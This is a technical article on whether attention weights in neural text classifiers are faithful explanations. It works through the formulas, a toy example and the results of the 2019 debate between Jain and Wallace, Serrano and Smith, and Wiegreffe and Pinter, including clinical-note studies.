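# Attention Weights as Explanations: Measuring Explanation Quality Separately from Accuracy

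## How attention weights are computed and why accuracy does not test them as explanations

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process text, images or other sequences. It averages a set of vectors, one for each part of the input, using weights that the network computes separately for each input. These attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they are easy to display over a sentence as a heatmap, with darker shades for larger weights. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published such heatmaps as explanations of a network's output, treating the dark words as the reason for the prediction.

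The claim that attention weights explain a model's predictions has been in dispute since Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported experiments on text classifiers that seemed to contradict it. Some researchers now hold that nobody should present the weights of an ordinary model as an explanation. Others defend the practice under stated conditions, and still others would rather change the model or use a different explanation method. Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do and how to measure whether it succeeds. A model's accuracy settles neither question, as the arithmetic of a simple classifier shows.

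### The standard classifier

The model receives a text as T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder turns them into hidden vectors h₁ to h_T, one per token. In most of the early experiments, the encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards. Each hidden vector can therefore carry information from the whole text, not only from its own token.

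A scoring function then gives every hidden vector an attention score eₜ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Two scoring functions are common. Additive scoring comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014). Later transformer models use scaled dot-product scoring.

Additive: eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

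Scaled dot-product: eₜ = hₜ·Q / √m

Here v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters, m is the length of a hidden vector, and Q is a query vector, such as an encoded question when the task is to answer questions about a passage. A task of labelling a single text has no natural query, so Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, replace it with a learned context vector c: eₜ = cᵀ tanh(Whₜ + b). Jain and Wallace tried both the additive and the dot-product form and found the results generally comparable.

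The model next computes the pooled vector, z = Σₜ αₜhₜ. The output layer applies a linear map to it, which gives a real-valued score called the logit, and then a sigmoid (for two classes) or a softmax (for more) turns the logit into a probability. With two classes the prediction is

ŷ = σ(w·z + b₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Because the weights sum to one, the logit can also take another form:

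w·z + b₀ = Σₜ αₜ(w·hₜ + b₀) = Σₜ αₜsₜ

The token score sₜ is the logit that token t's hidden vector would give if it received all the attention. It differs from the attention score eₜ, which only sets the weight. In this model, the logit is a weighted average of token scores. This identity fails if a nonlinear layer stands between the pooled vector and the logit.

Suppose a model is given the three-word review "slow lovely film" and outputs the probability that the review is positive. Let w = (1, −1) and the bias b₀ = 0.

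| Token | Hidden vector hₜ | Attention score eₜ | Weight αₜ | Token score sₜ | αₜsₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (1, 2) | 2.08 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| lovely | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| film | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled vector is 0.8·(1, 2) + 0.1·(2, 1) + 0.1·(1, 1) = (1.1, 1.8). The logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which is also the sum of the last column. The sigmoid turns the logit into a probability of 0.33, so the model classifies the review as negative.

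A heatmap of this prediction would show only the column of weights. "Lovely" and "film" would have the same shade, although "lovely" raises the logit and "film" adds nothing to it. The heatmap also would not show what happened inside the encoder. With a BiLSTM, the vector at the position of "film" may depend heavily on the word "slow".

### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to improve translation. Earlier networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse on long sentences. With attention, the network computes a new weighted average of the source words' vectors for each word it produces. In models trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 on the full test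 set.

Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights as a grid of English against French words, and took it to show which source words mattered more for each translated word. In one plot, the weight for "zone" falls on "Area" and skips "European" and "Economic", as French word order requires. They wrote that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Kelvin Xu and colleagues applied the idea to image captions and listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention. In 2016, Jiwei Li and colleagues wrote that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", a sentence that Jain and Wallace quote as the common view.

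The BLEU scores show that a network with attention translates better than one without it, and the plots show that on a few sentences the weights fall where a bilingual reader would expect. Neither shows whether the output would have changed if the weights had been different.

Researchers still present attention weights as explanations, despite the dispute over the practice. In *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models* (2026), a study of lung cancer slides, the researchers overlay attention weights on images of tissue and conclude that the model bases a low-risk grade on well-preserved glandular structures. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, where they predict which laws apply to a court case. For each statute, their model computes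 three separate sets of attention weights over the sentences of the case and presents the top-weighted sentence from each set as the explanation. For the Indian offence of theft in a dwelling, one such sentence describes a complainant who found a storeroom open and the machinery gone. Pawar and colleagues know the 2019 objections, and they tested their explanations separately from their predictions.

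### Four separate questions

A prediction can be correct even when the heatmap shown with it is not faithful, plausible or useful, and vice versa.

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the predicted label matches the true one. Attention weights are not part of this comparison. If a developer replaced every heatmap in a report with a different picture and left the predictions alone, the accuracy would stay the same.

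Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, so it does not depend on the true label. Serrano and Smith state that a model can produce an incorrect output and still be interpretable, provided the explanation identifies the factors that mattered in the calculation. Suppose "slow lovely film" is a positive review. The prediction of 0.33 is then wrong, but "slow" still lowered the logit, and a developer who wants to fix the error needs to know that.

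It is just as easy to produce the converse case, a correct prediction with an unfaithful explanation. Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". Their model correctly classified the review as negative, giving it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its heatmap highlighted "waste". They then constructed a second set of weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Presenting the second heatmap as a record of the original computation would misdescribe that computation, but the prediction would still be correct. The two sides of the debate disagree about whether the experiment also discredits the first heatmap.

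The measured results for the statute predictor show the same separation. Pawar and colleagues trained it on two collections, one of European Court of Human Rights cases with 10 possible articles and one of Indian cases with 100 possible sections of the penal code. They measured predictive quality by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every statute equal weight. They tested the explanations by running the model again, once without the top-weighted sentences and once with only those sentences.

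| Measure | European cases | Indian cases |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.763 | 0.355 |
| Statute no longer predicted once the sentences are gone | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| Statute still predicted from the sentences alone | 90.2% | 70.9% |

The model predicts far better on the European cases, but the sentences it highlights there are seldom necessary for the prediction. Pawar and colleagues suggest that long case descriptions are repetitive, so the remaining sentences still contain the deleted information. The table shows that the second row could not have been inferred from the first, but the collections differ in too many ways for it to prove a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. The percentages are also hard to judge on their own because the paper gives no figures for randomly chosen sentences.

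Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), distinguishes it from faithfulness, but applied work often conflates the two. In *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a BiLSTM with attention and plotted its weights for one sarcastic comment as a heatmap. Most of the weight fell on the words for "holier-than-thou" and "aura". They concluded that the model's decision logic is highly consistent with human judgment. They had shown only that the heatmap looks right to a reader who already knows why the comment is offensive, and a model that relied on something else could produce the same heatmap.

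Usefulness is how much an explanation helps someone do a stated task, such as catching the model's mistakes. Measuring it requires people to attempt the task with and without the explanation, but claims of usefulness usually lack this evidence. Abdullah (2026) estimates the remaining life of jet engines in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction...* and calls the heatmaps "directly actionable by maintenance engineers", but reports no trial with engineers. Faithfulness alone would not make an explanation useful. Bibal and colleagues point out that if an explanation did not also have to be transparent to its user, the most faithful one would be the black-box model itself.

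### The basic measures

Most tests of faithfulness either change something in the model and record the effect, or compare the ranking of tokens by attention with a ranking from another method. The same few measures appear throughout the literature.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two output distributions are:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|, with the sum running over classes.

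With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) equals the change in the probability of either class. If the weights in the example change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the logit becomes 0, the probability becomes 0.50, and the TVD is 0.17. A decision flip, which is a change in the model's top-ranked class, is a coarser measure.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their midpoint M = (α₁ + α₂)/2:

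JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁‖M) + ½ KL(α₂‖M), where KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

JSD is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, regardless of the text's length. For the two sets of weights just given, it is 0.31. Jain and Wallace apply JSD to attention weights and TVD to outputs, whereas Serrano and Smith apply JSD to outputs, so a JSD value is hard to interpret without knowing which distributions it compares.

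Gradient importance measures how much the output changes per small change in one input token. For the token at position t, it is gₜ = |∂ŷ/∂xₜ|, where xₜ is the input entry for the word at that position. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute it, so that it describes the effect of changing a word while its share of attention stays as shown in the heatmap.

Leave-one-out importance is cruder and needs no calculus. It is the TVD between the model's original output and its output when rerun without token t. If each hidden vector in the example depends only on its own token, deleting a token only rescales the remaining weights. Removing "slow" then changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and raises the probability to 0.62, which flips the decision and gives "slow" an importance of 0.29. The importance of "lovely" is 0.04 and that of "film" is 0.02. "Film" has an importance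 above zero even though its token score is zero, because its share of the attention passes to the other two words. Jain and Wallace use both gradients and leave-one-out scores as measures whose meaning is at least clear, without treating either as the truth about a model.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, states how well two rankings agree. Go through all T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D), and compute

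τ = (C − D) / (T(T − 1)/2).

τ is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the example, attention and leave-one-out importance agree on two of the three pairs, and the third is tied in attention weight, so τ is 0.67. (A common variant corrects for ties and gives 0.82.) Because τ counts every pair equally, if most words in a long text are irrelevant, their nearly arbitrary order can outweigh agreement about the few that matter. The hospital discharge summaries in Jain and Wallace's diabetes task average 1,858 tokens, or about 1.7 million pairs, and Jain and Wallace concede that such noise may have lowered their correlations.

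## The case against reading attention weights as explanations

In 2019, two research groups independently tested whether attention weights identify what a text classifier's output depends on. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with other measures of importance, then replaced the weights to see whether the output changed. Serrano and Smith erased the items with the highest weights. Both groups concluded that people should not present attention weights as the reason for a prediction. Their evidence comes mainly from recurrent networks, the usual encoders for such tasks at the time.

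Presenting an attention heatmap with one dark word as an explanation implies that the model produced its output because of that word. If that is true, moving the attention weight to an unrelated word should change the output. If the output stays the same, the model's attention to the original word doesn't adequately explain it, even if the word looks like a sensible reason.

### Jain and Wallace's two requirements

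Jain and Wallace state two properties that faithful attention weights should have. The weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients, and changing them should produce a corresponding change in the prediction. If different weights produce the same prediction, they argue, those weights explain it equally plausibly.

They tested both properties on three kinds of task. In seven data sets, the model chooses between two labels: two sets of film reviews, tweets that may report an adverse drug reaction, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, news articles on business or world affairs, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one labelled for diabetes and the other for type of anaemia. In four others, it answers questions about either CNN news articles or the short artificial stories of the bAbI collection. In the last, SNLI, it decides whether one sentence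 entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

Most of the experiments use a BiLSTM. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so its hidden vector for "film" contains information only about "film".

### Agreement with other measures of importance

For every test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out importance, and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings. The table gives the mean τ for some of the tasks. Where it shows two values, there is one for each class.

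| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

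Across all tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Most of the weak correlations on long documents are statistically significant, but Jain and Wallace attribute this to the documents' length, since a thousand tokens are enough to detect even a slight tendency.

The formula for the gradient shows why the encoder matters so much. With L for the logit and the attention weights fixed, the gradient importance of token t in a two-class model with an averaging encoder is

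gₜ = σ′(L) · αₜ · |w · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ|

The factor σ′(L) is the same for every token in the text, so it does not affect the ranking. The weight αₜ is itself a factor of the gradient, which makes some agreement between the two rankings almost inevitable. In a BiLSTM, a change to one word alters the hidden vectors at every position:

gₜ = σ′(L) · |Σⱼ αⱼ w · ∂hⱼ/∂xₜ|

A word can have a large gradient even when its own position has almost no attention weight, because it affects the output through its neighbours' hidden vectors.

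Jain and Wallace concede that noise from irrelevant words may have lowered τ, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains the result. First, the noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet for the BiLSTM those two measures correlate with each other more strongly than either does with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI is an exception. Second, the noise should also affect the averaging encoder, yet its attention weights correlate with leave-one-out scores more strongly than the BiLSTM's do, by about 0.375.

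These comparisons show that long texts do not force τ towards zero, but they do not fully answer the objection. With an averaging encoder, αₜ enters the gradient of irrelevant words too, so even their order is not arbitrary. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important tokens. They also say that how strong the correlation should be is "admittedly subjective".

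### Changing the weights without changing the output

Jain and Wallace tested the second requirement without using another measure of importance. They ran the encoder once, kept its hidden vectors, and gave the output layer averages of those vectors computed with different weights.

In the simpler version, they randomly shuffled each text's weights among its tokens 100 times, measured the TVD between the original output and each new one, and took the median. If a heatmap with one very dark word describes the computation, shuffling should usually change the output substantially, because the large weight almost always moves to another token. Yet many texts had a high maximum weight and a median change close to zero. In the negative film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste", shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. Attention and gradients also agreed only weakly on that review,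 with a τ of 0.29.

Random shuffling shows what typically happens. To find out how different the weights can be, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial attention. Let α̂ be the model's own weights and ŷ(α) the output under weights α. They looked for k alternative sets of weights that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1/(k(k − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε for every i.

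The first sum rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards variety among the alternatives, so that the search does not return the same answer k times. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many answers can add up to a larger TVD. In practice, they replaced the constraint with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and optimised by gradient descent. For each text, they recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

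The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights reaches its maximum of about 0.69 only when no token receives weight in both. On most tasks, many texts had alternative weights that produced the same output even though their divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find when one token had a high original weight, but the effect was weak. Every data set contained texts where the model put most of its attention on one word and very different weights produced the same output.

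One of their published examples is a bAbI story that reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", with the question "Where is Sandra?" *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses it to illustrate the whole argument. The original weights favour "garden" in Sandra's sentence, the adversarial weights favour "garden" in John's, and the output changes by only 0.003. The example is weak evidence because both positions contain the correct answer, "garden", so even a model that depended heavily on its attention weights could give the same answer from either position.

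The diabetes task is an exception to the general pattern. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output greatly, and the adversarial search found only weights similar to the original ones. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the positive prediction fails if the model gives them too little weight. A negative prediction depends on the absence of such words, which isn't tied to any particular position in the text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, saw the same dependence when they retrained these classifiers. On the diabetes task, every replacement they tried for the attention weights reduced the F1 score to zero. Attention weights can therefore pass this test when the evidence is concentrated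 in a few words.

Jain and Wallace conclude only that, since substituting other heatmaps yields the same prediction, nobody can say the model made the prediction *because* it attended to the input in one specific way. They concede that the attention module itself might score the adversarial weights as unlikely. Critics soon developed this point into the objection that detached weights do not belong to any real model. Jain and Wallace also allow that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for one label. They think a model should then highlight all of them, but accept that someone might be content with one.

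### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention identifies the important hidden vectors entering the attention layer, a lower standard than identifying the important words of the text. If the weights fail this test, the failure cannot be attributed to the encoder mixing information from different words.

Their erasure test sets one or more attention weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and runs the output layer on the new average. Without rescaling, the pooled vector would shrink towards zero, and the output layer would receive inputs unlike any in its training. The encoder does not run again, so if "slow" in "slow lovely film" has influenced the hidden vector for "film", erasing the "slow" position does not remove that influence. Leave-one-out importance, by contrast, deletes the word before the encoder runs.

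For a two-class model with a linear output layer, the effect of erasing token t has a simple form. If L is the original logit and sₜ the token score, then

change in logit = αₜ(L − sₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

For "slow" in the earlier example, the weight is 0.8, the token score is −1 and the logit is −0.7. Erasing the token changes the logit by 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.2, from −0.7 to 0.5, which flips the decision. The change depends on both the attention weight and the difference between the token score and the logit. Erasing a token with a large weight therefore has no effect if its score equals the logit, and strengthens the decision if its score favors the other class.

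Serrano and Smith applied the test to models that sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to models that sort IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings. Some models have a single attention layer over all the words of a text. Others are hierarchical. They combine words into sentence vectors and then apply attention to the sentences, and in these models the test erases whole sentences. Serrano and Smith tested each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes a token only with its nearest neighbours, and with no encoder. Across the four datasets, that makes 24 models, 16 of them with an encoder.

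The first test compared the effect of erasing only the item with the highest attention weight with that of erasing another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output distribution more, and in most of the exceptions the two items had almost equal weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top weight exceeded the other by 0.4. The predicted class seldom changed, as these percentages of decision flips show.

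| Attention over | Encoder | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Recurrent | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Words | Convolutional | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Words | None | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| Sentences | Recurrent | 9.2 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Sentences | Convolutional | 4.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| Sentences | None | 20.7 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 26.4 |

With a recurrent encoder, erasing the word or sentence with the highest attention weight left the model's decision unchanged in at least 85% of texts. For words, this could be because a long review contains plenty of other evidence. Serrano and Smith find the result more surprising for sentences, because these models usually divide their attention among ten or fewer sentences.

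Erasing one item doesn't test whether attention ranks a group of items well, so Serrano and Smith next erased items from the top of the ranking down until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ideally, they would have compared attention with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. They instead compared it with a random order, an order by gradient, and an order by the product of gradient and attention weight. If any of these flips the decision with fewer erasures, attention has not found the smallest set.

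The gradient here is the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, which is different from the gradient Jain and Wallace used. With a linear output layer, it depends on how much the hidden vector raises the predicted class's score relative to the others. The attention ranking uses only the weight, the gradient ranking uses only the vector's content, and the product ranking uses both.

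Removing attention weights from largest to smallest usually flipped the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order. Ordering them by gradient was clearly better. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order found a smaller decision-flipping set than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of attention weight and gradient was often slightly better than ordering by gradient alone.

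In 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision more often than erasing only the item with the highest gradient. Choosing the item by the product of attention weight and gradient beat attention alone in all 24, sometimes by a wide margin. In the word-level convolutional model for Amazon reviews, erasing the top item by attention changed the rating in 8.1% of texts, compared with 35.4% for the top item by the product. So erasing a single word was often enough to change the rating, but that word often didn't have the highest attention weight. Attention weights are informative, but a heatmap of them leaves out the gradient.

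Even the better rankings often required erasing a large part of the text before the predicted class changed. In some of the recurrent models, the median text kept its predicted class until nearly every item was gone. Softmax attention typically gives a few items high weights and the rest very low ones, so a heatmap suggests that a few words determined the prediction. Serrano and Smith found many texts where the prediction stayed the same after all those words were removed and changed only after many low-weight items were removed too. They add that an explanation of hundreds of words would be of little use to a reader even if every word were necessary.

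They acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict. It counts only influence on the top-ranked class, but a high weight may mark evidence that changed the probability of another class. The method also suits classification better than translation or text generation, where almost any change to the model could alter the chosen word. They tested only additive attention in the last attention layer.

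### How a recurrent encoder spreads a word's signal

Both groups suspected that the recurrent encoder caused much of this. Because a BiLSTM carries a running state from word to word, its hidden vector for "film" can record the sentiment of the whole phrase "slow lovely film". Training optimizes only for the correct final label, so nothing requires the vector for "film" to represent the word itself. Tutek and Šnajder identify this lack of a word-level objective as the likely cause of the problem.

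Suppose the encoder has spread the negative signal of "slow" over the whole phrase, so that the three token scores are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.7 instead of −1, 1 and 0. The original weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a logit of −0.77 and a probability of 0.32. If the large weight moves from "slow" to "film", the logit becomes −0.70 and the probability 0.33. The same move changed the probability by 0.17 when each vector represented only its own word. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, so when the token scores are close together, no choice of weights can change the output much. Erasure also has little effect, since every sₜ is close to L.

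Serrano and Smith test this account by varying the encoder. A convolutional encoder can pass a word's signal only one or two positions to either side, and in the word-level models, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures than with a recurrent encoder. Without any encoder, an even smaller share of items had to be erased, and attention identified important items about as well as gradients did, or better. The table of single erasures shows the same pattern less consistently. The word-level model for Yahoo questions is an exception, because removing its encoder made a single erasure slightly less likely to change the predicted topic. Serrano and Smith point out that topics have clear keywords, such as "basketball", so a question may contain several words that are each enough to identify its topic.

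Removing the encoder also lowered accuracy. The word-level models, whose attention weights best described their decisions, were the least accurate, scoring 3 to 6 percentage points below the recurrent version.

Tutek and Šnajder tested directly whether the signal is spread across the hidden vectors. They passed each vector through the output layer by itself to get each token's score as a probability. In a sentence from a film review, most words, including neutral ones, had almost the same probability as the full prediction. For additive attention, they also averaged these single-word probabilities over correctly classified texts and, in a separate test, replaced the trained weights with equal ones.

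| Task | Mean probability from single hidden vectors | F1, trained weights | Loss in F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | 0.887 | 95.9 | 2.3 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.811 | 90.9 | 9.8 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.712 | 84.2 | 2.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.625 | 88.3 | 10.0 |
| Anaemia | 0.568 | 92.4 | 21.6 |

On the news articles, an average hidden vector is almost enough to predict the label by itself, so the model hardly needs its attention weights. On the anaemia records, which average more than 1,900 tokens, most vectors barely favour either label, and discarding the weights lowers the score by over 20 points. Spreading is therefore strong in short texts and much weaker in long documents, where the model depends more on the weights.

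As the account would suggest, equal weights reduced performance less when the model had more recurrent layers. They lowered the IMDB model's F1 by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two, and 1.2 with three. Tutek and Šnajder describe these runs as preliminary.

### Clinical notes and weights borrowed from a linear model

Misleading heatmaps are most dangerous where people act on them. Later in 2019, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace repeated the experiments on hospital records in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. Three tasks use intensive care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient has. Two more concern readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery. The notes average between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens per patient.

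The correlations between attention and gradients were about the same as before, from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging encoder. Shuffled and adversarial weights again left most predictions unchanged. Jain and colleagues report that this time the result held for all the encoders they tried, including the averaging one. Signal spreading cannot explain the result for the averaging encoder, because each of its hidden vectors depends on a single word. Part of the insensitivity must arise after the encoder, where the output layer can turn quite different averages into nearly the same probability.

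The study also introduced a new kind of substitute. Adversarial weights are artificial, and a sceptic may doubt that they mean anything. Jain and colleagues therefore took weights from a model that is easy to interpret, a logistic regression that sees only which words occur in the notes and ignores their order. It assigns each word a coefficient β, the amount by which the word raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome. They turned the sizes of these coefficients into attention weights:

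αₜ = exp(|βₜ|) / Σⱼ exp(|βⱼ|), where βₜ is the coefficient of the word at position t.

A word's weight then depends on its general association with the outcome and, unlike learned attention, ignores the surrounding sentence. Jain and colleagues inserted these weights into a trained BiLSTM at test time, and also trained new BiLSTMs with the weights fixed from the start. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

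| Task | BiLSTM without attention | Learned attention | Log-odds weights at test time | Log-odds weights in training | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

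Attention improves prediction here by 8 to 13 points over a BiLSTM without it. Most of the gain remains when log-odds weights from a different model replace the learned ones, even though the two sets often differ considerably. For one patient, they highlighted different parts of the notes, but the outputs were 0.798 and 0.800. If a hospital used the model's accuracy to justify the attention heatmap, it could justify the other heatmap nearly as well.

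However, swapping in the log-odds weights at test time lowered performance by 5 points on the task with 25 conditions, and the differences on the surgical tasks are uncertain because the test sets contain only 48 knee patients and 75 hip patients with complications. The log-odds weights also favour words that predict the outcome, so they may sometimes pick out a second piece of good evidence in the notes. In that case, the learned heatmap is incomplete but not necessarily wrong. A doctor who sees only one of the two heatmaps cannot tell whether the learned one is incomplete or wrong.

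## The case that attention can explain under stated conditions

Jain and Wallace argued that if very different attention weights produce the same output, nobody can present the original weights as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject that inference. But they found the weak correlations between attention, gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing, and they think whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task.

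Wiegreffe and Pinter also propose tests that a researcher can run before presenting a model's attention weights as an explanation. In the slides for their paper, they list three conditions for faithful attention. It should be necessary for good performance, hard to change without changing the predictions, and useful to a model that sees words out of context. A fourth test measures how much attention weights normally vary between random seeds.

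### Two objections to swapped weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that attention weights cannot be detached from the parameters that compute them. Training adjusts the scoring function together with the encoder and the output layer, so each depends on the others. Jain and Wallace's adversarial search bypasses the scoring function and gives the output layer new attention weights, chosen separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this removes the reason attention looked like an explanation, which is that the model learned which tokens to attend to. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the substitute weights.

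The review "slow lovely film" shows how unconstrained the search is. Suppose each hidden vector depends only on its own word. The search can move the weight of 0.8 from "slow" to "film" in this review without changing the weights in any other review. A trained model cannot do that, because its scoring function gives "film" the same attention score everywhere. If that score rises, "film" takes a larger share of the weight in every review that contains it. Since the token score of "film" is 0, the predictions for "wonderful film" and "dreadful film" both move towards 0.5. A BiLSTM is more flexible, because its hidden vector for "film" varies with the surrounding words, but it still uses one set of parameters for all texts.

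Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that the search succeeds, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single output number. They point out that shuffling the weights had a larger effect on the CNN questions, which have many possible answers. Ju and colleagues (2021), whom Bibal and colleagues quote, go further and say that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

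The other objection concerns exclusivity, the requirement that no very different explanation fit the prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, either phrase could be a fair reason for a negative label, and one being a reason does not rule out the other.

How far this helps depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, Wiegreffe and Pinter say, exclusivity doesn't matter and people should judge the heatmaps. If it has to be faithful, they accept exclusivity as a well-defined requirement, so a model that can produce very different weights for the same prediction is a real problem for attention. The remaining question is whether a trained model can do this, not just a search over detached weights.

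Sarthak Jain replied to an early version of these objections in a blog post, which *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023) later summarised. Jain asked whether attention shows which of several valid causes the model used. Jain agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model and not one heatmap, but asked why they then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. This is a fair complaint about common practice, because if the weights have meaning only together with the parameters, a doctor or judge who sees just the heatmap lacks most of what they need to interpret it.

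### Equal weights as a baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class data sets, using the same kind of BiLSTM with additive attention. They first tested whether the models need attention at all by training each one again with the attention weights frozen at equal values, so that the pooled vector was a plain average of the hidden vectors. The table gives F1 scores for the positive class.

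| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention barely improves performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that swapping weights on such tasks cannot show whether attention explains predictions on tasks that need it. They drop the two news tasks from their later tests and keep SST as a borderline case.

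*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (2022) applies the tests to models that estimate the colour of the light in a sequence of images. It treats an advantage over uniform weights as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and advises against investigating attention further without one.

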